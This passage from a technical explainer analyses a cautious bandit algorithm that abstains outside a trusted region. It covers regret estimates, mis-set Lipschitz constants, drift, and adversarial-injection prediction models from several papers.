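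Ten seeds, the number Liaw and Plaut used, are enough to compare averages but not to find rare disasters. If a disaster happens in 1 per cent of runs, a tester who does ten runs has about a 90 per cent chance of not seeing it. The tester needs 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

The other measurements are useful only if the tester knows what values to expect. In the earlier example with Cauchy inputs, a reward of 1 − |x| and half a million rounds, the mean loss from one commit is at most about 12, and noise will rarely add more than 5. An observed loss of 30 would therefore show that some assumption is false. By the algorithm's formulas, the learner should certify about 1,860 of its 2,080 intervals and abstain on about 154,000 inputs, including 24,200 outside the ball, while the best policy would abstain on 250,000.

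### When a good long-run guarantee misleads

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm has sublinear regret with Cauchy inputs, while always abstaining has linear regret. The algorithm must therefore win eventually, but the theorem doesn't say when. One can estimate this from the algorithm's formulas, with L = 1 and noise of variance 1:

1. An interval of length w at position x receives about Tw/(π(1 + x²)) inputs over T rounds.
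2. If the average reward there equals its true mean, the learner certifies the interval after the first whole number of commits above b/(|x| − 1 − w)², where b is the constant in the confidence radius.
3. Multiply the smaller of these two numbers by the loss per commit, |x| − 1, and add up the results for all harmful intervals inside the ball.

Always abstaining loses about 0.28 per round, or T × (1/2 − ln 2/π) over T rounds. The table gives the resulting regret estimates, which do not come from Liaw and Plaut's paper.

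| Rounds | Always abstain | Commit everywhere in the ball | Liaw and Plaut's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,800 | 7,700 | 7,000 |
| 100,000 | 28,000 | 89,000 | 32,000 |
| 500,000 | 140,000 | 484,000 | 74,000 |

The first estimate for the algorithm is the roughest. It is closer to 6,600 if the number of visits to each interval varies by chance and closer to 7,300 if it doesn't.

Over 10,000 rounds, the algorithm loses two and a half times as much as a learner that never acts, and does only slightly better than one that commits everywhere in the ball, because it has too little time to learn. At x = 3, for example, it needs 20 commits to certify an interval that receives only about 15 inputs. Over 500,000 rounds, the corresponding interval receives about 200 inputs and needs 27 commits. The algorithm overtakes the learner that never acts at about 130,000 rounds.

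This can be easy to miss on a plot. The regret axis on Liaw and Plaut's poster runs to 200,000, so a difference of 4,000 near the left edge would be barely visible.

For a short run, the designer can shrink the ball. With a radius of 2, regret over 10,000 rounds falls to about 900. But if the existing policy worked on every input, with a reward of 1 each time, the smaller ball would increase regret from about 700 to 3,000. The right radius depends on how likely the designer thinks the policy is to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

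In Liaw and Plaut's model, a loss is irreparable only for a fixed horizon T, so a tester can make any finite loss look negligible by running the simulation for long enough. The warning sign is a low average regret alongside a single loss too large for the user to tolerate. A longer horizon also changes the learner itself, because it explores to a radius of ln T, which is 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. The tester should therefore use the real horizon and state the largest tolerable loss in absolute units. If a mistake would be permanent whatever the horizon, Liaw and Plaut suggest modelling it as a trap instead.

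### Setting L too low

If the designer underestimates L, the reward can fall faster with distance than the learner allows for. Suppose the designer will accept a mean loss of up to 10 per commit and believes that L is 1. The trusted region can then extend to a distance of 10. If L is really 10, a commit at the edge could lose 100 on average.

The same error can make the learner give up good opportunities. Suppose the reward rises from −0.8 to 0.2 across an interval of length 0.1, so its mean is −0.3 and its slope is 10. With L set to 1, the learner assumes that no reward in the interval is more than 0.1 above the mean. It eventually certifies the whole interval as harmful, including the fifth of it where the reward is positive. With the correct L of 10, the learner would allow for rewards up to 1 above the mean and would not certify the interval as harmful.

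A tester can detect an L that is too low by comparing average rewards at different inputs. If narrow intervals around 2 and 3 have averages of −1 and −7, each accurate to within 0.5, the reward falls by at least 5 over a distance of about 1, so an L of 1 is too low. Passing this check doesn't prove that L is high enough, because the reward may fall faster where the learner has never committed.

Standard methods for estimating L don't help much here. The algorithm in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) first explores the whole range uniformly to get a crude estimate, and it essentially assumes that the slope of the reward changes smoothly too. *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026) also estimates L from a uniform grid. A cautious learner can't risk trials all over the range, since it needs L to avoid them. The 2011 paper also describes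 an approach for ordinary optimisation that uses the smallest L consistent with the data, but that is the most dangerous value a cautious learner could choose.

With bounded losses, a wrong L is much less serious, because it slows learning without making any single trial more dangerous. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) compares regret bounds of order T^(2/3) multiplied by a factor that depends on L. The factor is L^(1/3) if the learner knows L, √L if it adapts to an unknown L as well as possible, and L if it guesses 1. When L is 10, guessing 1 makes the bound about 4.6 times larger than knowing L would.

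The designer of a cautious learner should instead take L from outside knowledge, such as a physical limit on how quickly conditions can worsen, and stop the learner if the data contradict that value. Setting L too high makes the learner refuse too many inputs. If L is really 1 and the designer uses 10, the radius of the ball in the example shrinks from 10 to 1. With Cauchy inputs, the learner would then refuse half of all inputs instead of 6 per cent.

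### A distance that misses what matters

No value of L is high enough if the distance leaves out the feature that causes harm. For example, if a self-driving car measures familiarity by speed and the curve of the road but not by ice, an icy road can be at distance 0 from a dry one.

If 2 per cent of the journeys in one cube are icy and lose 100 each, and the others gain 1 each, the mean reward is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02. The learner will eventually refuse every journey in the cube, although 98 per cent are safe. If only 0.5 per cent are icy, the mean is about 0.5, and the learner keeps accepting every journey, including the icy ones.

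A missing feature produces large losses close to the origin, where the learner expects none. Rewards within one cube may also fall into two separate groups, and the estimated L keeps rising as the tester compares closer inputs. Before deployment, the designer can ask experts for pairs of situations that look alike but differ in danger, then check that the distance separates them. Adding the missing feature fixes this but gives the learner another dimension to explore.

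Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that real rewards may be smooth only in pieces. If rewards change abruptly at a known point, such as the freezing point of water, the designer can place a cube boundary there to prevent the learner from generalising across it.

### Too many cubes

With five numbers per input and half a million rounds, almost every input falls in a cube the learner has not visited, unless the inputs are tightly clustered. The learner needs 276 commits to certify a cube with a mean reward of −1, so it hardly ever certifies anything.

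A tester could mistake the low number of certificates for evidence that the ball contains no harmful inputs. The tester can avoid this mistake by measuring the share of commits that are first visits to a cube. If that share stays near 100 per cent, the learner is behaving almost exactly like the policy that commits everywhere in the ball, and its regret will be almost the same.

The designer can remove features that don't affect the reward or use larger cubes, though larger cubes make it harder to separate good inputs from bad ones. Otherwise, the ball has to be small enough for the designer to accept the loss from committing anywhere in it.

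### A region that never grows

A learner that declines every input outside its ball collects no evidence that could justify enlarging the ball. In the Cauchy example with half a million rounds, the learner is right to refuse the 24,200 inputs outside the ball. If committing were worth 1 at every distant input, the same refusals would lose 24,200 in total, and the learner would observe nothing outside the ball that distinguishes the two cases.

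Inputs just inside the ball give the best available evidence of whether the boundary is too tight. If they give high rewards and the learner has certified few cubes there, the boundary is probably too tight. The learner could then use the Lipschitz condition to move the boundary outwards, but it needs enough data at the edge. In this example, an interval at x = 13 receives about 12 inputs over the whole run. After 12 commits the confidence radius is still 3, so even if every reward were 1, the lower bound would be about −2.

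Pooling all inputs between 12.75 and 13 gives about 240 observations and a lower bound of about 0.06, so with L = 1 the boundary can move by only 0.06. A designer who suspects the learner refuses too often will therefore usually need evidence from another source, such as a simulator, a mentor, or trials in which someone else can prevent the harm.

### Drift

Liaw and Plaut assume that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the mean reward at each input never changes. In practice, either the distribution or the mean rewards may drift. If inputs move away from the origin, the learner stays safe but abstains on more of them, and its regret may become linear. Testers can detect this shift quickly by watching for a rising abstention rate outside the ball.

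A change in rewards is more dangerous because the learner's old evidence makes it harder to detect. Suppose the learner has committed 1,000 times in one interval for an average reward of 0.5, and the mean reward there then drops to −5. With the settings for half a million rounds, it commits another 174 times before it certifies the interval, losing 870. With no history in that interval, it would commit only 5 times and lose 25. If committing in a certified interval later becomes safe, the learner never finds out, because it never returns there.

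The learner can detect a drop in rewards sooner by comparing recent rewards with older ones in the same cube. It can also discard old observations and let certificates expire, but it then has to test harmful places again. In the Cauchy example, the learner loses about 64,000 on intervals that it eventually certifies, and cancelling every certificate could repeat most of that loss.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

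Liaw and Plaut leave it to future work to extend the guarantees to inputs that are not independent draws. Several papers from 2026 allow such inputs, but they study a prediction problem where every mistake counts the same. They use a model that Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty introduced in 2023.

In this model, some inputs are clean, meaning independent draws from one distribution, and an opponent injects the rest. The learner doesn't know which are which. It answers 0 or 1 or abstains, and the correct answer always follows one fixed rule from a known class. The papers count two kinds of error separately:

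- A mistake is a wrong answer on any input, clean or injected.
- A needless abstention is an abstention on a clean input. Abstaining on an injected input is free.

Unless the learner can abstain without penalty, an opponent could force endless mistakes on a threshold rule by repeatedly injecting the midpoint of the interval where the threshold might still lie, as in the earlier example of an infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the threshold is between 0 and 1, and clean inputs are spread evenly over that range.

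*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem when the learner knows the clean distribution. In the threshold example, the method scores the remaining uncertainty as 1 + Tρ, where ρ is the length of the interval. For each new input, the learner calculates what the score would become if each possible answer were correct. It abstains if both scores are above three quarters of the current one. Otherwise it gives the answer with the higher score, so a mistake always reduces the score by at least a quarter.

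In a run of a million rounds, each mistake at a midpoint halves the interval. After about 20 mistakes, the interval is shorter than one millionth and the learner starts abstaining at the midpoint. On average, clean inputs land in an interval this short less than once per run, so the learner rarely abstains needlessly. For any class with VC dimension 1, the general bound is at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions.

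If the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, it can't tell whether a tiny interval matters, since most clean inputs might fall there. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that the two kinds of error must then add up to at least order √T in the worst case, even for VC dimension 1. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Divide the run into about √T blocks of √T rounds. In each block, the inputs come from a set of about √T candidates, of which exactly one has the answer 1.
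2. Choose one block at random to be clean and let the opponent inject the others. All blocks look alike to the learner.
3. If the learner abstains, the chance that the input was clean is about 1/√T.
4. If it answers before the special candidate has appeared, its chance of being wrong is also about 1/√T. In a constant fraction of blocks, that candidate never appears.
5. Either choice therefore adds an expected error of order 1/√T per round, or √T over the run.

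Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension d when the clean distribution is unknown and the opponent fixes the injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then reduced the errors to the lowest possible order. Over T rounds, their learner makes about T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) needless abstentions for any α from 0 up to 1. Their proof still works if the opponent also chooses the clean inputs, as long as those inputs arrive in random order.

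*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) lets the opponent choose the answers too, so the correct rule can drift. The method uses pairs of rules that bracket a possible rule from below and above. Each pair answers where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ, so it never makes a mistake that the bracketed rule would have avoided. Montasser counts only mistakes beyond those made by the best single rule in hindsight. If the best rule changes during the run, this standard may be easy to meet.

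The table gives the rates for a million rounds and VC dimension 1. Only the first row contains actual bounds. The other rows omit constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the class.

| Setting | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Known clean distribution, Blanchard and colleagues | 48 | 2 |
| Unknown distribution, Yu and Blanchard | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Unknown distribution, Blanchard and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 |
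| Arbitrary answers, Montasser | 10,000 more than the best rule | 10,000 |

The results for an unknown distribution need extra conditions on the class when the opponent reacts to the learner. Linear classifiers meet these conditions. The methods of Blanchard and colleagues would also typically take time exponential in d.

These guarantees limit the number of mistakes but not their size. In Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example, a processor guesses which branch of a program to execute next, and a wrong guess wastes a little computing time. In Liaw and Plaut's problem with L = 1, however, an opponent could inject an input at a distance of a million, where one wrong commit could lose almost a million, so even 48 mistakes would be far too many. A designer could apply the prediction method only inside a ball of radius 14, so that 1,000 mistakes would lose at most about 14,000. The learner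 would then refuse every input outside the ball and give up any reward available there.

The feedback also differs. Yu and Blanchard, Blanchard and colleagues, and Montasser all study a censored version in which the learner sees the correct answer after predicting either 0 or 1, but not after abstaining. If 1 means that committing is worthwhile and 0 means that it is harmful, a bandit learner that predicts 0 will decline and find out nothing. When it commits, it sees a noisy reward instead of the correct answer. The guarantees therefore do not carry over directly, even when losses are bounded.

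A tester can use the model's way of counting errors. In a simulation, the tester knows which hostile inputs were injected, and can report needless refusals of ordinary inputs separately from refusals of hostile ones. When losses are unbounded, the report should give the size of the loss from each wrong decision to act, as well as the number of such decisions.
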